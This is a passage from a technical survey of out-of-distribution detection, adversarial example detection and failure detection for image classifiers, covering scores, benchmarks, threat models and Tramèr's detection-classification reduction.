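| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Nearest neighbors | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Energy and the Mahalanobis distance have nearly the same average, but each fails badly on collections that the other handles well.

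### Combining features and logits

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for such differences. The last layer reduces hundreds or thousands of features to one logit per class, which discards much of the information in the features. If the cat–dog network has 512 features and two logits, the features can change in at least 510 independent directions without affecting either logit. An image can be very unusual in those directions and still get a confident answer. Scores that measure only how unusual the features are have the opposite weakness, because they ignore which class the image resembles.

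ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two kinds of information in four steps:

1. Find the directions in feature space along which the training images vary most.
2. For a new input, measure the length of the part of its features that lies outside those directions, called the residual.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the top logit on training images.
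4. Add this number to the list as the logit of an imaginary extra class, and apply softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score.

With logits of 2 and 0, a virtual logit of 1 gives the extra class a probability of 0.24, and a virtual logit of 4 gives it 0.87. Ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by α × residual + energy, so ViM adds a correction for unusual features to the energy score. On a network trained on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD collections, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier score.

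### The likelihood paradox

A classifier's features mainly capture what helps to separate the known classes, so Li and colleagues at New York University doubt that any score based on them measures unfamiliarity. A more direct approach would be to train a generative model, which estimates the probability density of the images themselves, and flag images with a low density, or likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that flagging inputs with low likelihood under a generative model can fail completely. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photos, gave higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photos, so a likelihood threshold would flag the CIFAR-10 photos first.

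Their explanation is that the models capture low-level statistics, such as how pixel values vary, rather than what the image shows. For one family of models, they showed mathematically that the effect would persist for any setting of the parameters. They also suggested that likelihood may be a poor guide in principle in high dimensions. For example, a bell-shaped distribution over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photo, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has its highest density at the point where every number is 0. But random samples lie at a distance of about 55 from that point, and practically none fall near it. An input at that point would therefore have the highest likelihood despite being extremely unusual.

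Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) give a further reason in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that ranking images by their true density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates the training images from uniform random noise. A model can learn to tell animal photos from noise without learning to tell them from photos of house numbers.

One remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second model trained on perturbed images, so that the low-level statistics cancel. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.93 for this likelihood ratio at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, and reports that its own method does better.

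### Training with outliers

All the classifier-based scores so far can use an existing network as it is. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the network also sees a large set of auxiliary images, called outliers, which are separate from the OOD images used in the test. Training minimizes

classification loss on familiar images + λ × outlier loss

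where λ sets the weight of the second term. For a classifier, the outlier loss is usually smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The cat–dog network would learn to output 50/50 on photos of furniture, buildings and so on, in the hope that it will then do the same for an airplane.

Liu and colleagues instead trained the network to give outliers a high energy and familiar images a low one. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the average false positive rate was 51% for the MSP of a network trained without outliers, 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with their energy-based training. The outliers came from a huge set of web images that its creators later withdrew because some were offensive. When suitable outliers are unavailable, researchers can synthesize them. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin,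 2022) blends photos from different classes and trains the network to reject the labels of all the photos in the blend.

### What the outlier methods estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each of the many methods trained with outliers would compute with unlimited data and perfect training, to see whether the methods differ in principle. The resulting formulas all use the two factors in the equation at the start of this section, where p is the probability that the input is in-distribution instead of an outlier, and q is the probability of the top class if it is in-distribution.

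- Energy training ranks inputs by p. So does a plain classifier that separates familiar images from outliers.
- A network with an extra "none of these" class ranks inputs by p × q if one uses the highest probability among the known classes.
- Outlier exposure with K classes ranks them by p × q + (1 − p)/K.

The last two look almost the same but can disagree, as these invented values for the cat–dog network show.

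| Photo | p | q | p × q | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Puppy from behind | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fox | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Outlier exposure rates the fox as more acceptable than the puppy because, with only two classes, an outlier still gets a probability of 1/2 for each class. With 1,000 classes, that probability drops to 1/1,000, so the extra term adds almost nothing to the score.

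The choice of formula made little difference. Averaged over five combinations of training data and outliers, the false positive rate was 61% for an ordinary classifier and between 18% and 20% for the main outlier methods. But the outlier methods were much less effective at near OOD detection. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and CIFAR-100 the OOD data, the ordinary classifier accepted 60% of the OOD images and outlier exposure 54%, while a score that used only p accepted 78%. With the roles reversed, the figures were 81%, 85% and 95%. The auxiliary outliers were general web images, and training on them evidently did little to help the network detect classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend p × q as the safest choice when the kind of OOD input is unknown.

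This result also qualifies the case for judging an input by its familiarity alone. The optimal estimate of p depends on which outliers one assumes, and if the actual outliers differ, the label probabilities that the field set out to replace can work better.

### How the field tests its detectors

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, OpenOOD uses CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet as near OOD data, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD data. Zhang and colleagues sorted these datasets into near and far by their content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. They used SSB-hard, which draws on classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked images, as near OOD data. They used Textures, images of plants from iNaturalist, and OpenImage-O,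 a varied collection of photos from the web, as far OOD data.

Such tests are hard to build well. Wang and colleagues found that Textures has a category called "bubbly", which overlaps with ImageNet's "bubble" class, so a detector can be marked wrong for correctly accepting an image of a bubble. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers included classes that also appeared in the OOD test data, so detectors trained on those outliers had already seen some of the classes meant to be unknown. Zhang and colleagues removed that overlap. They also set aside separate OOD images for choosing a detector's settings, because many earlier researchers had used the test images to choose them.

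Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much that separation matters. They fitted a linear classifier to the features to separate familiar images from OOD ones. In one version, they fitted it on half of an OOD collection and tested it on the other half. In the second, they fitted it on other OOD collections and tested it on a new one. AUROC fell from 0.989 in the first version to 0.917 in the second on ImageNet, and from 0.945 to 0.747 on CIFAR-100, where a score with no fitting reached 0.808. The classifier had mostly learned to recognize particular collections. Tuning a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images did not cause this problem. Lee and Kang add that there is no general theoretical guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of OOD data will work on another.

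In OpenOOD's standard test, the familiar images are all unshifted. A "full-spectrum" version adds covariate-shifted ones, such as blurred photos of dogs, which the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues found the full-spectrum version much harder for all the methods they tried. They also compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every data set.

### Results in 2026

There is still no OOD score that is best on every collection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on 14 existing OOD collections, using a strong image classifier called EVA02-L. Seven of the scores had the lowest false positive rate on at least one collection. Mahalanobis++, which rescales the features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, had the lowest rate most often. The table shows the best results on the five collections that OpenOOD uses with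 ImageNet, and on a new one that Rozumnyi and colleagues built.

| OOD collection | OpenOOD group | Lowest false positive rate | Score | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | far | 1.2% | ViM | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.988 |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.941 |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | ViM | 0.927 |
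| Fi-ImageNet-1k | not included | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ | 0.842 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 21 scores for each collection, and a user could not know in advance which score that would be. Textures now looks harder than NINCO, although overlap with ImageNet classes may explain part of this.

The new collection consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set. They were mislabeled, and closer inspection shows that their contents fall outside the 1,000 classes. One image labeled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Other OOD collections may also differ from ImageNet in style, which could make their images easier to detect. This collection has the same style as ImageNet, and its images had already misled the people who first labeled them. Even the best of eight classifiers accepted 64% of them as in-distribution.

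Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, let a user name both the known classes and things that don't belong to them. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and flagged images that matched those names better than the ImageNet names. This lowered the false positive rate of the best model on the new collection from 72% to 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the unknown classes, the rate fell to 6%. So the features could separate the images, and the difficulty was in guessing which unknown classes might appear. On the easier NINCO collection, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also uses names of unwanted classes, reports a false positive rate of 61%, far above the 17% for EVA02-L.

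### Detectors that fail in a new domain

Nearly all of these tests use everyday photos. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (August 2026) compared nine scores on such photos and on microscope images of tissue. They used the same vision-language model throughout, and for the MSP and energy scores they trained only a small final layer on each domain's known classes. In the main tissue test, five types of colorectal tissue were known classes and three others were OOD.

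| Score | AUROC, ImageNet photos against iNaturalist | AUROC, colorectal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Energy | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.931 | 0.796 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score usually ranks the unfamiliar tissue as more familiar than the familiar tissue. Energy, the best of the nine scores on iNaturalist, was worse than guessing on the tissue data. Wisell and Sekeh report the same general pattern with four other models, including one trained on biomedical images that improved every score.

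SABRE measures how well each score detects out-of-distribution inputs in a small labeled sample from the new domain. A score with an AUROC of A on the sample gets a weight of 2A − 1, or zero if that is negative. Energy, with an AUROC of 0.436, would get a weight of zero, and the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.796, would get 0.59. Language models then choose up to three scores to run on each image, and SABRE combines the results using the weights.

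On colorectal tissue, the weights raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.763. The language models contributed little to this gain. Choosing scores at random with the same weights gave 0.766, weighting all nine scores gave 0.787, and the best single score reached 0.799. The improvement came from the labeled sample, which needed only 50 images.

That sample has to contain OOD images from the new domain as well as familiar ones, because computing an AUROC requires both. A hospital could collect examples of tissue types its network wasn't trained on, but it would then be choosing a detector based only on the unknown classes it had thought of. Measuring the scores locally also doesn't help when all of them are poor. On stomach tissue from another source, the best of the nine scores reached an AUROC of only 0.542.

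## How adversarial example detection judges an input

A hospital that chooses an OOD score using 50 labeled images assumes that later images will resemble those 50. Researchers who study adversarial examples can't assume this, because an opponent chooses the inputs, possibly after studying the detector.

Suppose a detector catches 999 of 1,000 altered photos. If later altered photos come at random from the same source, about one in 1,000 will get through, but an attacker who finds one that gets through can send it every time. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compare a system that fails once in a billion cases with one that never fails. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, whereas an attacker looks for the failure directly. They therefore call robustness a "negative goal", meaning that the defender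 has to show that no attack works.

The argument also matters when there is no attacker. If a determined attacker can't make a system fail by changing its input, random changes of the same size are unlikely to do so.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Most researchers use a mathematical definition of an adversarial example. For a photo x with true label y, an altered photo x′ is an adversarial example if

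d(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the network's answer on x′ is not y

where d is a measure of distance and ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The assumption is that such a small change doesn't affect the true label.

Two distances are common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Moving all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photo by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74.

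The limit ε is part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without a threat model, nobody can test a claim that a detector is secure, because its defenders could dismiss any failure as out of scope.

- Goal: The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake.
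- Capability: For images this is usually the distance limit. A malware author may change a program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.
- Knowledge: A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a random number, but only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

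They concede that distance limits don't match many real threats well, since a real attacker may not care whether a change is small. They defend the limits as precise enough to test, and argue that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

### What the detectors measure

Many detectors use the network's internal features, because an attack that changes the answer must also change some of these features, which may leave traces. One such detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, and others estimate the density of training features around those of the new input. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) represents the network's whole computation as a graph whose nodes are active units and whose edges are the connections between them. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacked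 ones.

A detector of this kind depends on the network it was built for. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, moved feature-based detectors to new networks and tested them with attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector. Without any adjustment, the average AUROC was 0.299, far worse than guessing. Adapting the detector with their method raised the average to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for training a new detector from scratch. But at its fixed threshold, the adapted detector correctly classified only 71% of images as clean or attacked.

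Another approach compares the input with a cleaned copy. In feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi published in 2018, the detector makes the copy by reducing the number of colors in the image or smoothing it slightly, then runs both through the network. Suppose the cat–dog network gives an altered cat photo a 95% probability of "dog", but gives the smoothed copy only 30%. The gap of 65 percentage points suggests that the first answer depended on fine detail that someone may have added. The network's answers for some unaltered photos also depend on fine detail, so the threshold for flagging an input must be high enough to allow for them.

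A detector can instead compare an input with a generative model's reconstruction of it. MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced in 2017, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. They are trained only on ordinary images, so they tend to rebuild those well. MagNet flags an input if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original or if the classifier responds to the two differently. This requires no examples of attacks, but an autoencoder may also rebuild an unusual, unaltered photo badly.

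### Looking at a sequence of queries

These detectors judge one input at a time, while stateful detection examines a series of queries for signs that someone is preparing an attack. A black-box attacker often has to send thousands of slightly different versions of the same image to learn how the network responds. In 2020, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed comparing each query with earlier ones from the same account. A later system, Blacklight, compares fragments of each query with those of all recent queries, whoever sent them.

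Honest users also send similar images, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second step. Once the system has found at least 15 similar queries, it checks whether the probability of the first query's predicted class follows a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift in one direction, whereas those for camera frames should vary without a trend.

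They tested this on sequences of 50 queries from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On each data set, the system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included camera frames and noisy copies of a single image. With its default settings, Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged 96 of the 100 camera sequences on ImageNet and all 100 on CIFAR-10. In a separate test on only 20 images per data set, an attack that adapted to the new system's similarity check produced no adversarial example within 50,000 queries on any image. Blacklight also stopped this attack on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the attack succeeded against it on 35% or 55% of images, depending on the version.

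Stateful detection works only against attackers who need many queries. A white-box attacker can compute the adversarial image on a private copy of the network and submit it in a single query.

### Why the field expects adaptive tests

The simplest test of a detector uses a fixed attack, designed to fool the classifier without regard to the detector. If the detector learned from examples of attacks, the test images may come from the same attack or an unseen one. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses both kinds of test, plus one with images from a different data set. It sets the threshold on clean images alone, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 2%. This is realistic because a defender has plenty of clean images but doesn't know what the next attack will look like.

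An unseen attack is still a fixed attack, because it is not designed to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against such attacks necessary but "of very limited utility". Standard attacks were developed against earlier defenses, so they may work badly against a new one for reasons that a real attacker would soon discover. Many detectors that did well against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

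In an adaptive test, the attack must target the particular detector under test, stay within the stated limits and still fool the classifier. Otherwise a high detection rate may only mean that the attack was weak. Even a good adaptive test can refute a claim of robustness but cannot prove it, because a better attack may exist.

### Tramèr's reduction

A strong adaptive attack takes skill and effort to build, so it helps to have a quick way to check whether a claim of robust detection is plausible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides one by proving that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

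In the proof, a detector is a system that either assigns an input to a class or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on a photo x with true label y if two conditions hold:

- It accepts x itself and labels it y.
- For every photo within distance ε of x, it either rejects the photo or labels it y.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects every input. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust at distance ε/2 only if it assigns y to every photo within ε/2 of x.

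Tramèr builds the classifier from the detector. Given a photo z, which may have been altered, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search the photos within distance ε/2 of z for any that the detector accepts, and return that photo's label. If there is none, guess.

Now suppose that the detector is robust at distance ε on x, and an attacker has changed x into z, moving it by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, its label is y, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is bound to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted photo, w. By the triangle inequality,

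d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector labels w as y too. The classifier therefore returns the right answer whatever the attacker does. This holds for every photo on which the detector is robust, so the classifier is robust at ε/2 on at least as large a share of photos as the detector is at ε.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

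Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects z whenever some photo within ε/2 of z gets a different label from z. Suppose this detector accepted an altered photo z with a wrong label, where z is within ε of x. Then every photo within ε/2 of z would have that wrong label, including the one halfway between x and z. But that photo is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x. The detector may reject too many clean photos, because it accepts a photo only if every photo within ε/2 of it has the same label.

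### What the reduction implied about published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most papers didn't report robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr calculated a conservative figure from the error rates they gave:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, for attacks with an L2 distance of up to 4. These rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, and therefore a classifier with the same robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. A 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed, although none of the papers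 claimed such a breakthrough.

Raghuram and colleagues also reported robust detection on handwritten digits when an attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. This claim is clearly impossible, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn one digit into another.

The theorem's main limit is that the classifier it constructs is far too slow to use. Searching all the photos near z is intractable for a neural network, so a fast robust detector could exist even if no fast robust classifier did. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by spending more computation on each input. A shortage of training data seems to be what limits them, and the constructed classifier needs no more data than the detector did. On this view, a claim about detection deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent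 claim about classification. This is a judgment about current techniques, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so Tramèr also treated those results as claims about the worst possible attack. The reduction does not contradict a paper that claims only to catch certain known attacks.

Certified defenses avoid this problem because they come with a mathematical proof of robustness. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. The results would match this closely if the option to reject roughly doubled the distance a system can withstand and had little other effect.

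The proof relies on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover attacks such as stickers placed on an object, whose size researchers usually measure by the number of neighboring pixels changed. It also covers only single inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to stateful detection.

### Detectors from 2026

On CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace's detector scored above 96% on accuracy and the other main measures when the training and test images came from the same attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. If these results held in the worst case, Tramèr's formula would give a robust accuracy of at least 87%, and the reduction would then imply a classifier with 87% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.15. In 2021 the best classifier reached only 44% at about a third of that distance, so the results probably show that the detector recognizes these particular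 attacks. Ben Hmida and colleagues also trained the detector on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, and the reverse, but their protocol includes no adaptive attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran all three kinds of test in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. Their detector uses a vision-language model to measure how well each image matches 70 general descriptions of animals, vehicles, food and so on, then summarizes the pattern of matches in 43 numbers. Some of these numbers measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly blurred or shifted. A small network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the numbers into a score. The table gives the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 for three attacks. PGD changes pixel values in many small steps, CW looks for a small change that produces a confident error, and Flow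 moves pixels around instead of changing their values.

| Attack | Same attack in training | Trained only on PGD | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | – | 0.824 |
| CW | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| Flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |

The first column shows that these attacks leave recognizable traces, and the second shows that different attacks leave partly similar traces. Only the third column is relevant to security, and its values are upper limits because a stronger adaptive attack could lower them further.

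Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses adaptive attacks to train a second network, the verifier. The verifier learns to recover the true label from images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier itself. At run time, the system flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's answer. For example, a photo is suspicious if the classifier labels it "dog" but the verifier gives "dog" a probability of only 10%.

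Against an adaptive L∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.791, but 57% of successful attacks got past a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean images. Two other L∞ attacks that the verifier had not seen in training gave almost the same results. In a comparison on a single training run, removing the adaptive training lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.010. By Tramèr's formula, the full system has a robust accuracy of about 30%, far below the 79% that a classifier had reached at half the distance by 2021. The claim is therefore easy to believe, but the detector also performs well below what is possible for a slow detector under the reverse theorem.

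However, L2 attacks with a limit of 3 got past the detector 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. This limit is also looser than a limit of 8/255 on the change to each number in the photo, which allows an L2 distance of at most 1.74. On STL-10, which has larger photos, 38% of the attacks got through. This may be partly because the same L2 limit allows less change per pixel in a larger photo.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of images instead of single ones. Their detector compares a batch with a set of clean images by how widely the features are spread and how each image's features vary under added random noise. To decide whether the difference is large enough to flag, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and measures the difference for each split. It flags the batch if the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones. If the batch comes from the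 same distribution as the clean set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The table shows how often each version flagged a batch of ten attacked CIFAR-10 images.

| Measure | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feature spread alone | 100% | 19% |
| Response to noise alone | 49% | 39% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% |

Feature spread is the worse measure under the adaptive attack, although it looks far better on the fixed attack. The combined detector improved with more images per batch, flagging 99.8% of adaptive batches of 20 images and all adaptive batches of 30.

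These batches contained only attacked images. In batches of 50 images under a fixed attack, the combined detector flagged 90% of batches when three fifths of the images were clean, and 35% when four fifths were. Neither test measured how well the detector works when an adaptive attacker's images are mixed with many clean ones. An alarm also doesn't identify which images were altered, or prove that any were. The guarantee on false alarms covers only batches from the same distribution as the clean set, so a harmless change, such as a new camera, can also set off the detector.

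## The case for one shared task of failure detection

A new camera can set off the batch detector of Zhou and colleagues even if the network classifies every photo correctly. The alarm is right in that the photos have changed, but it is a false alarm for someone who only wants to know which answers to trust. Several groups of researchers argue that this is all most users want to know, and they want the fields to adopt one task, failure detection. In this task, a detector should flag an input if the network's prediction is wrong and accept it otherwise, whatever the cause.

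### Four families of methods

The fields already share most of their tools. Lust and Condurache sorted the methods in their survey into four families:

- Metric methods measure how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to training data. The Mahalanobis distance belongs here.
- Inconsistency methods change the input slightly and measure how much the network's output changes, as in feature squeezing.
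- Generative methods use a model of the training data to shift the input towards that data, then compare the network's outputs before and after, as in MagNet.
- Ensemble methods run several networks, or several versions of one network, and average or compare their outputs. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout are examples.

The table counts the methods in each field. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues appears in two columns.

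| Family | Predictive uncertainty | OOD detection | Adversarial example detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Generative | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Ensembles work best near a decision boundary, because each member puts the boundary in a slightly different place and the members disagree about inputs close to it. Far from the boundary, the members may all agree on a wrong answer. The two ensembles in the OOD column address this by training their members to disagree on extra outliers. Ensembles are also a poor defense against attacks, since networks trained on the same data tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

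Inconsistency methods assume that wrong answers are fragile, which fits adversarial examples better than the other two causes. On complex images, however, simple noise removal often can't erase an attack without damaging important parts of the picture. Generative methods suit both OOD and adversarial inputs, but they are little help in detecting a misclassified photo of a puppy from behind, because the photo resembles the training data.

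Lust and Condurache considered metric methods the most promising, because they were the only family with good results on more than one cause of failure. The main drawback of these methods is that most need examples of outliers to set the threshold.

The fields share tools, so researchers could test most methods on most causes of failure, but by 2021 hardly anyone had. Sharing tools doesn't prove that the fields have the same task.

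### Three pitfalls of separate testing

Jaeger and colleagues point out that papers on uncertainty, selective classification and OOD detection tend to open with the same goal of catching a classifier's mistakes in real use. They describe three pitfalls in how these papers test their methods.

The first problem is that the evaluation measures exclude some methods or favor others. The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score need probabilities, so they can't be used for a method that outputs a distance. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers can be computed from any score, but some methods change the network itself, which changes the mistakes to be detected. Such a method can raise its AUROC by causing extra mistakes that are easy to detect.

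The choice of metric can change which method looks better, as it did for ConfidNet, a module that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. Its creators reported that it had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the network more accurate, so Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, which reflects both the number of mistakes and how well the score ranks them. Dropout had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100 and 5.23 against 5.32 on CIFAR-10 (all values multiplied by 1,000).

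The second pitfall is that each field tests only a few causes of failure. Research on uncertainty and selective classification mostly used unshifted test data, and OOD research used new classes. Both largely left out covariate shift, although robustness researchers had already built many datasets of shifted images.

The third is the outlier label, which makes sense when there is no classifier, as can happen in anomaly detection. Most OOD papers, however, use a classifier, and its mistakes are easy to find with a labeled test set. Jaeger and colleagues propose using those mistakes directly, through the failure label.

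### Two answer keys

Suppose a test contains 1,000 images, of which 800 are familiar, 100 are blurred and 100 show new classes. The network misclassifies 40 of the familiar images and 30 of the blurred ones. If blur counts as a departure from the training data, the outlier labels and failure labels differ as follows.

| Images | Number | Outlier key: flag | Failure key: flag | Images on which the keys disagree |
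|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 800 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Blurred | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| New classes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 170 | 110 |

The two keys label 110 images differently, although their totals are similar. A detector that matched the outlier key perfectly would accept all 800 familiar images, including the 40 that the network misclassified, and reject 70 blurred images that the network classified correctly. It would catch 130 of the 170 failures, or 76%. Its AUROC would be 1 against the outlier key and 0.84 against the failure key.

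If blur did not count as a departure, the outlier key would flag only the 100 images of new classes, and a perfect detector would let through 70 mistakes instead of 40. The images themselves don't determine which version of the outlier key is right.

The failure key also changes with the network. If better training reduced the number of misread blurred images from 30 to 10, the failure key would flag 150 images instead of 170, while the outlier key would stay the same.

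### A benchmark across causes

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark from six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photos, tissue images, and ImageNet photos grouped into broad classes. The tests covered ordinary images, 15 types of corruption at five strengths, unseen subclasses such as new animal breeds, and new classes, both similar to the training classes and very different from them. The researchers tested small convolutional networks, which are an older design, and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

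The table compares two scores for the vision transformer on CIFAR-100. For the unseen subclasses, the network learned broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, with one class missing from each group.

| Test | AURC × 1,000, MSP | AURC × 1,000, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| Near new classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 219 |
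| Far new classes (small ImageNet photos) | 255 | 222 |
| Far new classes (house numbers) | 456 | 470 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the fourth row, for example, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images are failures, and the network classified only about 8,200 of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 190. MSP exceeds that minimum by about 50 and the Mahalanobis distance by about 30, a larger relative difference than the one between their raw AURC values.

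None of the methods from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of failures. On ordinary images and under covariate shift, the baseline, with or without Monte Carlo dropout, was the best or close to it. Three methods that need special training, including ConfidNet, did much worse on the more complex datasets. On ordinary wildlife photos, their AURC with the convolutional network ranged from 96 to 143, compared with 62 for MSP.

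Jaeger and colleagues concluded that OOD methods are useful only for a narrow range of shifts, mainly far new classes. Their results on near new classes are mixed. With the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance also beat MSP when the new classes were held-out digits (124 against 147, where lower is better), but it lost on unfamiliar wildlife (360 against 267).

They also found that other researchers may have underrated MSP because of a rounding error. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores a top probability extremely close to 1 as exactly 1, so many confident predictions tie. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions and lowered the AUROC for catching mistakes from 0.949 to 0.859. Storing the logits as 64-bit numbers almost eliminated the problem.

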